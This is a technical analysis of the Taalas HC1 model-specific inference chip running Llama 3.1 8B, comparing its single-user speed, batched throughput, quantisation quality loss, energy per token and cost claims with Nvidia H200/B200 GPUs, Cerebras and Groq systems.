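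HC1 reaches its limit much sooner. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that Taalas's public service holds at most 6,144 tokens, or about 4,600 words, a little below the roughly 7,000 tokens that the chip's transistor count would allow with a 16-bit cache. Taalas may have set the limit lower than the hardware requires, but the closeness of the two numbers suggests that the chip has little memory to spare.

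Taalas has not published HC1's speed at other lengths. The chip may slow down more than a GPU does as a text approaches 6,144 tokens. For each new token, Llama 3.1 8B does about eight billion multiplications with its weights, plus about 262,000 for every earlier token. The additional multiplications increase the arithmetic by about 5% halfway through the answer in the 1k/1k test and by 20% at 6,144 tokens. A GPU serving one user has plenty of idle arithmetic units for the extra work, but HC1 may not.

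Longer texts would therefore probably lower the multiple somewhat. Beyond the HC1 service's limit on text length, no multiple can be calculated because only the GPU can do the task.

### Where the Nvidia speeds come from

#### The H200

Taalas calls the H200 speed an "Nvidia Baseline" but doesn't name a source document. A likely source is Nvidia's *Performance*, an undated page of test results for NIM, the company's packaged software for running models. Nvidia's current guide, *Overview*, explains how to run such tests but no longer includes the results. A copy of the older page has the numbers but not the labels for GPU, precision and text length, so matching a table to the chart takes some guesswork.

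One table for Llama 3.1 8B gives 235 tokens per second for a single request, close to the 230 or so that heise reported for the H200. The table also gives 20 milliseconds to the first token and 4.24 milliseconds between later tokens, which would give 235 tokens per second for an answer of about 1,000 tokens. However, HC1 would be 72 times as fast as this, not 73 or 74, so Taalas may have used a different table or a different version of the page.

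If this is the right table, Nvidia used version 1.8.0 of NIM and sent one request at a time to an H200 in one of its DGX servers.

The weights probably had fewer than 16 bits each. The same page also lists slightly slower results that appear to be for the H100, the H200's predecessor. In the test of similar length, that GPU took 4.53 milliseconds per token. General Compute, a company that sells computing for AI, lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, just reading the 16-bit weights needed for one token would take about 4.5 milliseconds, leaving almost no time for anything else. Nvidia must have used fewer bits or divided the model between two GPUs, and it probably did the same in the H200 test.

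Using fewer bits would match what Nvidia did in a separate set of tests, where it ran Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights on the H200 and 4-bit weights on the B200. Those tests gave the chips as many requests as they could handle. With 8-bit weights, the H200's upper limit for one user would be 600 tokens per second instead of 300, so its speed on Taalas's chart would be 38% of the limit instead of 77%.

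An outside test gives no sign that Nvidia's figure of 230 tokens per second is too low. The developers of vLLM, free software for running language models, tested an H200 in their *Performance Benchmark*. The GPU handled eight requests at once and generated 128 tokens for each in 833 milliseconds, or about 154 tokens per second per request. It would have been somewhat faster with one request, so the result is consistent with Nvidia's figure but doesn't confirm it.

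#### The B200

Taalas ran the B200 test itself and has never published the settings. Anyone repeating the test would have to guess the precision, the software and its version, and whether the B200 handled other requests at the same time.

The closest outside measurement is for the B300. On 14 October 2026, Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Llama 3.1 8B on it with 16-bit weights, the 1k/1k lengths and one user. They used vLLM with its standard settings, and each token took 3.85 milliseconds, or about 260 tokens per second. HC1 would be 65 times as fast.

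Taalas's figure for the older B200 is 36% higher, so Taalas must have used better software settings, fewer bits or both. Either would have helped Nvidia in the comparison. Exstill also has a commercial reason to make Nvidia's GPUs look slow, but it used a standard vLLM setup that many companies would use. So 353 tokens per second is a reasonable speed for a B200, although a B200 can run faster.

### Fewer bits per weight

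Like HC1, which uses 3-bit and 6-bit weights, a GPU can run a compressed copy of the model. This makes the GPU faster because it reads less data for each token. The table applies the earlier calculation of the upper limits to 8-bit and 4-bit weights. The calculation leaves out the KV cache, which is small in this test.

| Bits per weight | H200 limit (tokens per second) | HC1's speed as a multiple of it | B200 limit (tokens per second) | HC1's speed as a multiple of it |
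|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 57 | 500 | 34 |
| 8 | 600 | 28 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 14 | 2,000 | 8.5 |

If a B200 could reach its limit with 4-bit weights, HC1 would be 8.5 times as fast, not 48 times. No ordinary setup reaches that limit, because a GPU has to do more than read the weights.

The measurements from Exstill show where the rest of the time goes. The B300 took 3.85 milliseconds per token on Llama 3.1 8B:

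- About 2 milliseconds is the time needed to read 16 gigabytes at the full rated bandwidth.
- About 0.75 milliseconds more goes on delays that grow with the size of the model, probably because the memory doesn't deliver its full rated speed.
- About 1.1 milliseconds is the fixed delay, which would remain even if the model had no weights at all.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the fixed delay to the GPU's flexibility. Software has to schedule each request and start a long series of small programs on the chip, and thousands of cores have to fetch and decode the instructions. The arithmetic units also work on blocks of a fixed size, so with one user, some of their work is multiplying zeros. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from how the delay behaves and did not time the individual steps.

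Compressing the weights shortens only the part of the time per token that depends on size. By Exstill's formula, a B300 would take about 2.5 milliseconds per token with 8-bit weights (about 400 tokens per second) and 1.8 milliseconds with 4-bit weights (about 560 tokens per second). HC1 would be 42 times as fast as the 8-bit B300 and 30 times as fast as the 4-bit one. These are estimates, since the formula comes from 16-bit models of different sizes, and a GPU may need extra time to unpack compressed weights.

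The fixed delay alone is almost 19 times as long as HC1's whole cycle of 59 microseconds, so compression could not bring the multiple much below 19 with this software. Better software could lower it further, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that a hand-tuned setup would roughly halve the B300's disadvantage against their own planned chips.

Taalas's speed advantage over a B200 running a 4-bit copy of the model is probably between the theoretical 8.5 times and about 30 times. It is hard to judge how far this falls below the advantage in Taalas's own test, because the B200 may not have used 16-bit weights there. Its 353 tokens per second is between the B300's measured 260 with 16 bits and estimated 400 with 8 bits, so either a well-tuned 16-bit setup or a mediocre 8-bit one could have produced it. If Nvidia's H200 figure already comes from 8-bit weights, that GPU can gain only from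 the step from 8 to 4 bits.

### How much quality HC1 loses

Speed tests don't measure the quality of the answers. Nvidia leaves accuracy out of its benchmarking guide and tells users to check it separately. That check matters more than usual for HC1, since Taalas admits that the compression makes the model worse.

The Kaitchup is blunter than Taalas about the loss of quality. It says that 3 to 6 bits is very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and "clearly impacts model quality" in this first chip. It also treats better quantisation as the easy part of the remaining work. Its author has worked for Taalas as a contractor on evaluation and quantisation and was enthusiastic about the chip, so his criticism carries some weight.

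Manohararajah and Thangarasa tried to measure the loss from outside. The usual method is to give a model a text and see how much probability it assigns to each actual next token. Taalas's service returns only the answers, without probabilities, so they had to work indirectly:

1. They asked the service to continue the openings of public documents.
2. They ran its answers through the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and noted how often HC1 had chosen a different token from the one the original would have chosen.
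3. They did the same with 35 compressed versions of the model whose quality they had already measured.
4. They used the relationship between disagreement and quality in those versions to estimate the quality of HC1's copy.

The test measures quality in bits per byte, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text, so a lower number is better. HC1's copy scored 14.6% worse than the 16-bit original, with a 95% interval of 12.5% to 16.9%. For texts of about 4,000 tokens, this means 0.62 bits per byte instead of 0.54.

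Exstill estimates that HC1's Llama performs at about the level of a model with 1.7 billion weights. Exstill has an interest in this result, because its own main design runs a model of that size. The test measures how well a model predicts text, so a 14.6% loss on it doesn't mean 14.6% more wrong answers to questions. Still, the method seems sound, and the result agrees with what Taalas and its contractor have acknowledged.

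If the estimate is right, someone satisfied with HC1's answers could run a much smaller model on a GPU. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes about 3.4 gigabytes. Exstill's formula gives a B300 about 600 tokens per second for a model of that size, so HC1 would be about 28 times as fast at similar quality, compared with 65 times when both chips run Llama 3.1 8B.

Alternatively, the GPU could run the 8-billion-weight model with 4 bits per weight and perhaps give better answers than HC1. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a widely used compression method, reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. The Kaitchup's comment suggests that Llama 3.1 tolerates such compression less well than some other models. Nobody has published a direct comparison of a 4-bit copy on a GPU with HC1 on ordinary tasks such as answering questions or writing code.

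### What trials of the public demo confirm

Anyone can test HC1's speed with Taalas's chatbot at chatjimmy.ai. heise reached almost 16,000 tokens per second. Hacker News users discussing sidnarsipur's post *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)* reported 15,000 to 16,000, about the same as CNX Software and ITdaily found. The software developer Willison (2026) left a video of the demo out of *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* because it would have looked more like a screenshot.

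These trials come within about 6 to 12% of the speed on the chart. An answer that takes 0.06 seconds is too fast to time by hand, so the testers presumably relied on the speed the website displays. But a visitor would easily notice if HC1 were only as fast as a B200, so the demo is good evidence that the chip is real and generates text at roughly the speed Taalas reports.

The website doesn't run the model on a B200 or an H200, so it is no evidence for the Nvidia speeds and doesn't show how Taalas and Nvidia set up those chips. Its users mostly typed short questions, which don't test how the chip handles long prompts, and they could easily miss a loss of quality in a fast answer to a casual question. heise wrote in February that the effect on more complex tasks was unclear.

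heise also noted that no third party had yet published independent measurements. The quality test from Exstill has since filled part of that gap, but the speed still lacks a controlled outside benchmark. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared HC1 with their own designs in November 2026, they used Taalas's figure of 17,000 tokens per second.

Artificial Analysis couldn't run such a benchmark with its current speed test for Llama 3.1 8B, which uses prompts of 10,000 tokens, more than Taalas's service can hold. It would otherwise be an obvious choice, since Taalas already used Artificial Analysis's results for three of the six chips. It measures how quickly tokens arrive from a provider's public service once the answer has started.

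## Speed for one user and total output

A GPU that serves a single user, as in Taalas's chart, leaves most of its capacity unused, so companies that offer models to the public process requests from many users together in batches. With large batches, an H200 produces about as much text in total as HC1 does for its one user, and a B200 produces nearly twice as much.

### How batching works

Suppose 100 people are using a chatbot on one H200. To add one token to each of their answers, the GPU goes through these steps:

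1. It reads the first layer's weights from HBM.
2. It multiplies all 100 users' lists of numbers by those weights.
3. It reads each user's own KV cache, because every conversation is different.
4. It does the same for the other 31 layers, and all 100 answers grow by one token.

Reading the weights takes as long for 100 users as for one. Only the caches add to the reading. With 16 gigabytes of weights, about 0.2 gigabytes of cache per user and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, one round takes at least

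(16 + 0.2 × number of users) ÷ 4,800 seconds

The table applies this formula to four batch sizes.

| Users in the batch | Time per round (milliseconds) | Tokens per second per user | Total throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 296 | 296 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 267 | 2,667 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 133 | 13,333 |
| 400 | 20 | 50 | 20,000 |

Going from one user to 100 makes the total output 45 times as large and reduces each user's speed to a little less than half. Going from 100 to 400 raises the total by only half and reduces each user's speed by more than 60%. At 400 users, the GPU spends most of its time reading caches, which also fill more than half of its memory.

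A real GPU falls short of these limits, partly because it keeps stopping to process new users' prompts. Nvidia measured the effect on an H200 with 16-bit weights, using 467-token prompts and 256-token answers.

| New requests per second | Time between tokens (milliseconds) | Tokens per second per user | Total output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 167 | 504 |
| 8 | 7 | 143 | 1,971 |
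| 16 | 9 | 111 | 3,809 |
| 32 | 16 | 63 | 7,025 |
| As many as possible | 36 | 28 | 10,121 |

Multiplying the total output by the time between tokens gives an estimate of how many answers the GPU was generating at once, which was about three in the first row and 360 in the last. The wait for the first token also rose from 0.02 seconds in the first row to 3.2 seconds in the last.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) compares a large batch to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but makes everyone wait at the stops, and a small batch to a race car. The operator of a GPU can choose any point between the two, but giving each user more speed reduces the total output. According to SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · B200 · Precision Comparison*, a B200 running the larger Llama 3.3 70B with 4-bit weights produced a total of 5,971 tokens per second when each user got 76. When each user got 108,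 which is 42% faster, the total fell by almost half, to 3,099.

### Total output on Llama 3.1 8B

The closest match to Taalas's test is Nvidia's table of results at maximum load, which includes Llama 3.1 8B at the 1k/1k lengths. One B200 with 4-bit weights generated 31,948 tokens per second, and one H200 with 8-bit weights generated 17,538. Nvidia used version 0.17 of its TensorRT-LLM software, which is now old, and warns that the results are not peak performance.

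These are a chipmaker's tests of its own products. MLPerf Inference is stricter. It is a set of tests run by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and research groups, and everyone who submits a result has to meet the same targets for accuracy and delay. Llama 3.1 8B joined in round v5.1, in September 2025. The model summarises news articles under one of three sets of rules, which Nvidia describes:

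- **Offline:** there is no limit on delay.
- **Server:** the first token must arrive within 2 seconds, and each user must then get at least 10 tokens per second.
- **Interactive:** the first token must arrive within half a second, and each user must then get at least 33 tokens per second.

The best results per Nvidia GPU in that round were 18,370 tokens per second offline, 16,099 in the server test and 15,284 in the interactive test. In the next round, v6.0, published in April 2026, the cloud company Lambda reached 160,403, 130,008 and 128,750 in the same three tests with eight B200s. Each GPU ran its own copy of the model with 4-bit weights, so dividing by eight gives a fair figure for one chip. Lambda attributes a gain of up to 9% over the earlier round to newer software alone.

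Nvidia's *AI Inference* lists the v6.0 results but has no H200 entry for this model. According to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the model was still part of round v6.1 in September 2026. A newer version of Nvidia's results table, probably from that round, gives 171,114 tokens per second for eight B300s, or about 21,400 each.

The last column below divides HC1's 16,960 tokens per second for one user by each GPU's total.

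| Test | GPU | Bits per weight | Minimum speed per user | Total per GPU (tokens per second) | HC1's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 1k/1k | H200 | 8 | None | 17,538 | 0.97 |
| Nvidia, 1k/1k | B200 | 4 | None | 31,948 | 0.53 |
| MLPerf v6.0 offline | B200 | 4 | None | 20,050 | 0.85 |
| MLPerf v6.0 server | B200 | 4 | 10 | 16,251 | 1.04 |
| MLPerf v6.0 interactive | B200 | 4 | 33 | 16,094 | 1.05 |

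So if HC1 serves one user at a time, its total output is about the same as the H200's, even though it is 74 times as fast for a single user. It is 48 times as fast as the B200 for a single user, but its total output is about half the B200's in the test with the same text lengths as Taalas's, and about the same under the MLPerf rules for live services.

The B200's total is lower in MLPerf mainly because the task is to summarize news articles. The articles are long and the summaries are short, so the GPU spends more of its time processing prompts, which don't count as output. In Nvidia's table, the same B200 generated 59,068 tokens per second when prompts and answers both had 128 tokens, but only 8,977 when the prompts had 2,048. HC1 would also lose output to long prompts, and Taalas has not published how fast it processes them. The 1k/1k rows are therefore the better comparison.

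MLPerf also requires the summaries to score at least 99% as high as those of the uncompressed model, and the B200s met that target with 4-bit weights. So a B200 evidently loses little quality on this task in reaching these totals. Exstill's estimate that HC1's copy predicts text 14.6% worse than the original uses a different measure, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### How many users can HC1 serve at once?

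Taalas has not published HC1's total throughput or said how many users one chip can serve at once. The company advertises "over 17k tokens per second per user" on its product page. "Per user" could mean that several people get this speed simultaneously, but it could equally be there because the chart uses that unit.

One HC1 can hold all of Llama 3.1 8B, so each chip in a server can answer a different user. Taalas told The Next Platform that the hardwired part of a chip holds eight billion parameters (another word for weights), which is the whole model. A commenter cited this in the Hacker News discussion of sidnarsipur's post, where people disagreed about whether the model needs one chip or a server of ten. If it needed ten, the output per chip would be only about 1,700 tokens per second.

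The lowest plausible total output for a chip comes from serving users one at a time. HC1 would then generate about 17,000 tokens per second while writing answers, but its average would be lower because it also has to process prompts. If it processed prompt tokens at the speed it writes, a 1k/1k request would take twice as long as the answer alone, and the average would fall to about 8,500 tokens per second. It probably processes prompts faster than that, since all their tokens are available from the start.

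The design might also allow a much higher total output. Each layer's weights are in a separate place on the chip, so while the tenth layer works on one user's token, the other 31 could in principle work on tokens for other users, like stations on an assembly line. With one token in each of the 32 layers, HC1 would generate more than 540,000 tokens per second. Taalas has not said whether the layers can work at the same time. The layers may share some circuits, and the chip may not be able to supply enough power to run them all at once.

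Memory would also limit how many users HC1 could serve at once. Taalas's public service holds at most 6,144 tokens. If that is all HC1 can store, it has room for three users in the 1k/1k test, which takes 2,000 tokens per user. Three users at full speed would bring the total to about 51,000 tokens per second, 1.6 times Nvidia's result for the B200 and 2.9 times that for the H200. If conversations were very short, more would fit and HC1's lead could be larger.

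#### Taking turns

A very fast chip that answers users one at a time can have a shorter average wait than its total output suggests. Suppose 400 people each ask for a 1,000-token answer at the same moment, ignoring the time needed to process the prompts. A B200 that writes all the answers together, at 31,948 tokens per second in total, finishes them after about 12.5 seconds. HC1, writing one answer at a time, finishes the first after 0.06 seconds and the last after 23.6. Its average wait is 11.8 seconds, slightly less than the B200's, although it has only about half the total output.

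However, the B200's users can start reading almost at once, while the last person in HC1's queue waits more than 23 seconds for any text to appear.

A GPU also reaches its full total output only when it serves many users at once. In Nvidia's test of the H200 with 16-bit weights, about 35 simultaneous users got a combined total of only 3,809 tokens per second. A company with a few dozen users at a time could get more output from one HC1 than from an H200 like this, without making anyone wait noticeably.

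### Making Nvidia GPUs faster for one user

An operator can also make a GPU generate one answer faster by accepting lower total output. Besides compressing the weights, operators have three main ways to do this, and the fastest systems combine them.

#### Splitting the model over several GPUs

Eight B200s can each hold an eighth of every weight table. For each token, they read their parts at the same time and then combine the results. Their combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second limits a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B to at most 16,000 tokens per second, almost as fast as HC1.

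In practice, eight GPUs can't get near this limit. At 16,000 tokens per second, they would have about two microseconds for each layer, including the time to exchange results. They would face the same kind of fixed delay as Exstill's B300, because ordinary software runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels. SemiAnalysis says each kernel writes its intermediate results to HBM for the next to read. New GPU generations have more memory bandwidth, but the delay before data arrives has hardly changed.

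#### One program for the whole model

TileRT, a program for Nvidia GPUs, is designed to reduce these delays by turning the entire decode phase into a single kernel that starts once and keeps running. Within that kernel, some parts of each GPU fetch the next weights while others calculate or exchange results with other GPUs. Intermediate results stay on the chip where possible.

On 10 August 2026, SemiAnalysis published tests of TileRT on eight B200s handling one request at a time. The tests used GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. With 8-bit weights and the 1k/1k lengths, TileRT generated 494 tokens per second for one user. The best results with conventional software were 136 at 8 bits and 256 at 4 bits. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, TileRT's speed fell to 340.

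This version of TileRT accepts only one request per server, so all eight GPUs are occupied until that request finishes. The server's total output is therefore 494 tokens per second, or about 62 per GPU.

Like Taalas, TileRT trades flexibility for speed, but to a lesser degree. Its developers have to prepare the program for each model in advance, and they may have to redo much of the work if the model's design changes. In August it supported only GLM-5, its update GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But GPU owners can load a different program the next day, and Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT in commercial services without having bought new chips.

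#### Speculative decoding

The third method produces several tokens from each reading of the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, as Nvidia describes, and the large model checks them together in one reading of its weights. It keeps the tokens before the first one that fails this check and replaces that one with its own.

In a hypothetical example, a large model needs 10 milliseconds per token, so it writes 100 tokens per second. A draft model needs 1 millisecond per token and proposes four at a time. If the large model accepts three on average and adds one of its own, the pair produces four tokens every 14 milliseconds, or 286 per second. The large model checks every drafted token, and the usual method of checking keeps the answers as good as before. The gain depends on how often the draft is right, so predictable text such as program code tends to go faster than a poem.

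Nvidia used speculative decoding for its best-known speed record. In May 2025 it announced 1,038 tokens per second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick on eight B200s. Maverick is a Meta model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The record was almost three times the speed that Taalas gave for a B200 in February 2026, even though Maverick uses twice as many weights per token as the model behind Taalas's figure.

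HC1's speed is 34 times the TileRT result and 16 times the 2025 record, but these ratios are poor measures of how the chips compare, because GLM-5 uses about 42 billion weights per token, five times as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and both Nvidia results needed eight GPUs. A fair test would run Llama 3.1 8B on the same eight GPUs with software tuned for it, but TileRT doesn't support that model. The results do suggest that Nvidia hardware can reach well over 353 tokens per second for one user when a whole server is dedicated to the task.

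### Nvidia's own chip for fast answers

By August 2026, Nvidia's AI chips were no longer only GPUs. In March, after licensing Groq's technology, Nvidia had presented the Groq 3 LPU and the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 of these chips. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times that of a B200's HBM. Even an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B would need at least 16 chips. The whole rack holds 128 gigabytes.

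The rack shares the computation for every token with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. The GPUs process the prompt and keep the KV cache, which needs a lot of memory. The Groq chips store the weights and do the arithmetic for much of the rest of each layer, then send the results back to the GPUs. The Groq chips can also run the draft model in speculative decoding, while the GPUs check its output.

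Nvidia describes speeds approaching 1,000 tokens per second per user, but its example, a model with two trillion weights, runs at about 400. It gives no figure for Llama 3.1 8B. The Groq bar in Taalas's chart, at about 600 tokens per second, comes from Groq's own service, not this system. So a headline such as "74 times faster than Nvidia" compared HC1 with a GPU from two generations earlier and left out the Nvidia product closest to it in purpose.

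### Who needs which kind of speed

A company with many documents to process needs high total output. Nvidia gives document processing and content moderation as examples of such work. If a company wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each by the next morning, the job takes 8.7 hours on a B200, 15.8 hours on an H200 and 16.4 hours on an HC1 that serves one request at a time. These times use the 1k/1k rates and exclude HC1's prompt-processing time. Nobody is waiting for any particular answer, so the HC1's ability to write each one in 0.06 seconds has no value in itself.

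Robots, which CNX Software mentions as a use for very fast inference, are the opposite case. A robot with its own chip has no other users to share a batch with, so a GPU inside it would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory. The single-user comparison is therefore the right one for a robot.

A voice assistant that answers directly would gain little from HC1's extra speed. People speak only a few tokens per second, so the assistant mainly has to start quickly. A first sentence of 20 tokens takes about 57 milliseconds at the B200's speed in the chart and about 1 millisecond on HC1. One participant in the discussion of sidnarsipur's post suggested that a voice assistant should reply within 600 to 1,000 milliseconds, since people find faster replies irritating, so saving 56 milliseconds would hardly matter. The extra speed would matter more if the model wrote 1,000 tokens of hidden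 reasoning before speaking, which would take the B200 2.8 seconds. The same participant suggested a better use for a small, fast model: it could keep judging whether the user has finished talking, then hand the question to a larger model.

Another suggestion in that discussion was to have HC1 write the drafts in speculative decoding. In the invented example above, HC1 would write the four draft tokens in about 0.24 milliseconds instead of 4, and the pair would reach about 390 tokens per second instead of 286. That is a useful gain but far less than 48 times, because the large model still takes 10 milliseconds for each check. Sending the drafts between the chips would use up some of the time saved. Ideally, the large model would also split text into the same tokens as Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta's larger Llama 3.1 models do.

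Software agents benefit most from single-user speed, because each step must wait for the one before it and the delays add up. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies already sell "fast modes" at premium prices and that OpenAI has been evaluating systems from Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq chips for such work. It also argues that most companies need only part of their capacity to be this fast. With GPUs, they can adjust that share from hour to hour, whereas a company that buys too many specialised chips has to leave some idle.

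HC1 has too little memory for its speed to help coding agents. SemiAnalysis is preparing a test based on real sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The median input is 140,000 tokens, which is almost 23 times what Taalas's service can hold and more than Llama 3.1 8B could handle on any chip.

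## Power and cost compared

HC1 uses roughly 260 times less energy per token than an H200 when each chip serves one user, and three to five times less when the H200 serves a full batch.

Taalas advertised neither of these numbers. In the February post, Bajic described HC1 as "costing 20X less to build, and consuming 10X less power" than "the current state of the art". In the same sentence, he claimed nearly ten times the speed, which matches a comparison with Cerebras, not Nvidia. The power claim also matches a comparison with Cerebras, and the cost claim probably does.

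### The claim of ten times less power

Taalas says its server uses 2.5 kilowatts. Bajic told The Next Platform that the server holds two x86 processors and ten HC1 cards, which use about 200 watts each. The cards would therefore use about 2,000 watts in total, leaving a plausible 500 watts or so for the processors, fans and power supply losses. The Kaitchup's figure of about 250 watts per card is probably the server's total divided by ten.

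Cerebras builds its wafer-sized processor, the WSE-3, into a system called the CS-3. Cerebras gives the system's peak power as 23 kilowatts, but *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, puts the wafer and the parts around it at 25 kilowatts.

| Source | Power of the Cerebras hardware (kilowatts) | Multiple of the Taalas server's 2.5 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
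| heise | 15 | 6 |
| Cerebras | 23 | 9.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | 25 | 10 |
| ServeTheHome | about 27 | 10.8 |

The lowest figure may describe an earlier generation. With any of the other three, "10X less power" is accurate to within about 10%.

The claim compares two machines without adjusting for how many tokens each generates. Ten HC1 cards serving one user each generate 169,600 tokens per second in total. To match that, a CS-3 would have to serve about 86 users at once, each at its full speed of 1,981 tokens per second. If it can serve only 20, Taalas's advantage in energy per token is much more than tenfold, and if it can serve several hundred, the advantage disappears.

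Cooling adds to the power either system needs. According to Xie and colleagues, the CS-3 needs cooling water at about 21°C, and Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma runs a large chiller plant to provide it. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks accepts water at up to 45°C, so its operator can often cool it without chillers. The Taalas server needs only air cooling.

Cerebras has since developed a successor, the CS-4, with three wafers in a rack that draws 125 to 135 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis expects its performance per watt to be at best slightly better than the CS-3's, so the CS-4 changes this comparison very little.

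#### "A tenth of the power" of an H200

The claim that Taalas uses a tenth of the power doesn't hold for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts and the B200 at up to 1,000, which is 3.5 and 5 times the 200 watts Bajic gives for an HC1 card. Nvidia's eight-GPU servers draw up to 10.2 kilowatts with H200s and 14.3 with B200s, or 4.1 and 5.7 times as much as the Taalas server. To use a tenth of an H200's power, an HC1 card would have to run on 70 watts, about a third of Bajic's figure.

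Even so, several outlets paired the two figures, going back at least to the day Taalas unveiled the chip. That day, SiliconANGLE's *Taalas raises $169M in funding to develop model-specific AI chips* (2026) gave HC1's speed as 73 times the H200's and said in the next sentence that the processor achieves this with a tenth of the power. It didn't specify a tenth of what, but a reader would naturally think of the H200. In August, SiliconANGLE joined the two figures in a single phrase. CBINEWS then made the comparison with the H200 explicit, writing in Chinese that HC1 consumed only a tenth as much power.

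heise also took GPUs as the baseline, for both the power and the cost. Bajic's post gives some grounds for this, because another sentence in it describes Taalas's chips as an order of magnitude faster, cheaper and lower in power than "software-based implementations". That phrase covers GPUs, but it covers Cerebras as well. CNX Software applied all three claims to Cerebras, and the wattages support that reading.

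In a consistent comparison, a Taalas chip would run at roughly nine times the speed of Cerebras and use a ninth to an eleventh of the power. It would run at 74 times the speed of an H200 and use between a quarter and a third of the power.

### Energy per token

A watt is one joule per second, so the energy needed for each token is

joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second

An HC1 card that uses 200 watts and generates 16,960 tokens per second uses about 12 millijoules per token. Dividing the whole server's 2,500 watts by the output of its ten cards gives about 15 millijoules per token. An H200 that uses 700 watts and generates 230 tokens per second uses about 3,000 millijoules per token.

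An H200 produces far more text from the same 700 watts when it processes requests in a batch. In Nvidia's test at maximum load with the 1k/1k lengths, it generated 17,538 tokens per second, or 40 millijoules per token. The table shows the same calculation for the B200 and for complete eight-GPU servers, assuming that every GPU in a server performs equally well.

| System | Chip or card alone (millijoules per token) | Multiple of HC1 | Whole server (millijoules per token) | Multiple of HC1 |
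|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, one user per card | 12 | – | 15 | – |
| H200, one user per GPU | 3,043 | 258 | 5,543 | 376 |
| B200, one user per GPU | 2,833 | 240 | 5,064 | 344 |
| H200, full batch | 40 | 3.4 | 73 | 4.9 |
| B200, full batch | 31 | 2.7 | 56 | 3.8 |

Batching removes almost all of the difference because a GPU uses most of its energy for work that many users can share, such as reading the weights. HC1 is still more energy-efficient, even though it is made on an older manufacturing process than Nvidia's.

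HC1's energy advantage over a batched GPU may be smaller than the table suggests. The GPU figures include the energy for processing 1,000-token prompts, while HC1's speed covers only writing the answer. If HC1 took as long to process a prompt as to write an answer of the same length, its card would need about 24 millijoules per answer token. A batched B200 would then use only 1.3 times as much, and a batched H200 1.7 times. But if HC1 can serve several users at full speed at once, it would use less than 12 millijoules per token.

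#### Rated and measured power

The GPU wattages above are ratings for the most power a chip may draw over time, which is also the heat its cooling has to handle. A GPU serving a single user may draw far less because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller Llama models. Across the settings compared, the median power reading was 216 watts on an H200 and 313 watts on an H100. The H200 was the NVL version, which Nvidia rates at up to 600 watts, so its median was just over a third of its limit.

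If an H200 drew 216 watts while generating 230 tokens per second, it would need about 0.94 joules per token instead of 3. HC1's advantage for a single user would then be about 80 times instead of 258. This estimate is rough because the 216-watt figure comes from several models and batch sizes, and the 230 tokens per second figure comes from a different version of the GPU.

Short answers can raise the energy per token again, because part of the energy each request uses is fixed and a short answer spreads it over few tokens. In the same study, an H200 running Llama 3.2 3B one request at a time used 4.1 joules per token, although that model has fewer than half as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B.

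*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports direct measurements of the effect of batching, made by recording one H100's energy use 50 times per second while it solved maths problems. Going from one request at a time to 64 reduced the energy per answer token by a factor of 43 to 47, depending on the model. Dividing the two single-user estimates for the H200, 0.94 and 3 joules, by 45 gives 21 and 68 millijoules, which are on either side of the 40 millijoules calculated from Nvidia's throughput.

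Since a rating is a maximum, a batched GPU may also use somewhat less energy than the table shows. HC1's 200 watts are harder to judge because Bajic didn't say whether this was a measurement, a rating or an average, or how much power the card draws between requests. Futurum, a technology research firm, notes in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) that both the speed and the power are company figures that still need independent validation.

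#### What the energy is worth

At an assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens would cost:

- 0.04 cents on a Taalas server
- 0.16 cents on a server of fully batched B200s
- 15 cents on a server of H200s with one user each

For batch work, switching from B200s to HC1 would therefore save about a tenth of a cent in electricity per million tokens, which is too little to justify buying new hardware. The lower power use matters more to a company that can't get enough power for its data centre. If it only needs Llama 3.1 8B, it could generate 3.8 times as many tokens with the same power supply on Taalas servers as on fully batched B200 servers, not counting power for cooling.

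### The claim of twenty times lower cost

Taalas has not said what "to build" includes. It most naturally means the cost of making one more machine, including the chips, circuit boards, other parts and assembly. That would leave out the $30 million Taalas spent developing HC1, the cost of electricity and staff, and any profit. Elsewhere in the same post, Bajic claims only "an order-of-magnitude reduction in total system cost", which usually means about ten times. The two figures may cover different things, or one may be a looser statement of the other.

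Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a Cerebras rack cost $350,000 before memory prices began to rise in late 2025, and $450,000 after the increase. Both figures include the CS-3 and a separate server with six terabytes of memory for the KV cache. The wafer costs only about $20,000. Much of the rest goes on custom masks for routing around defects, special power modules and cooling.

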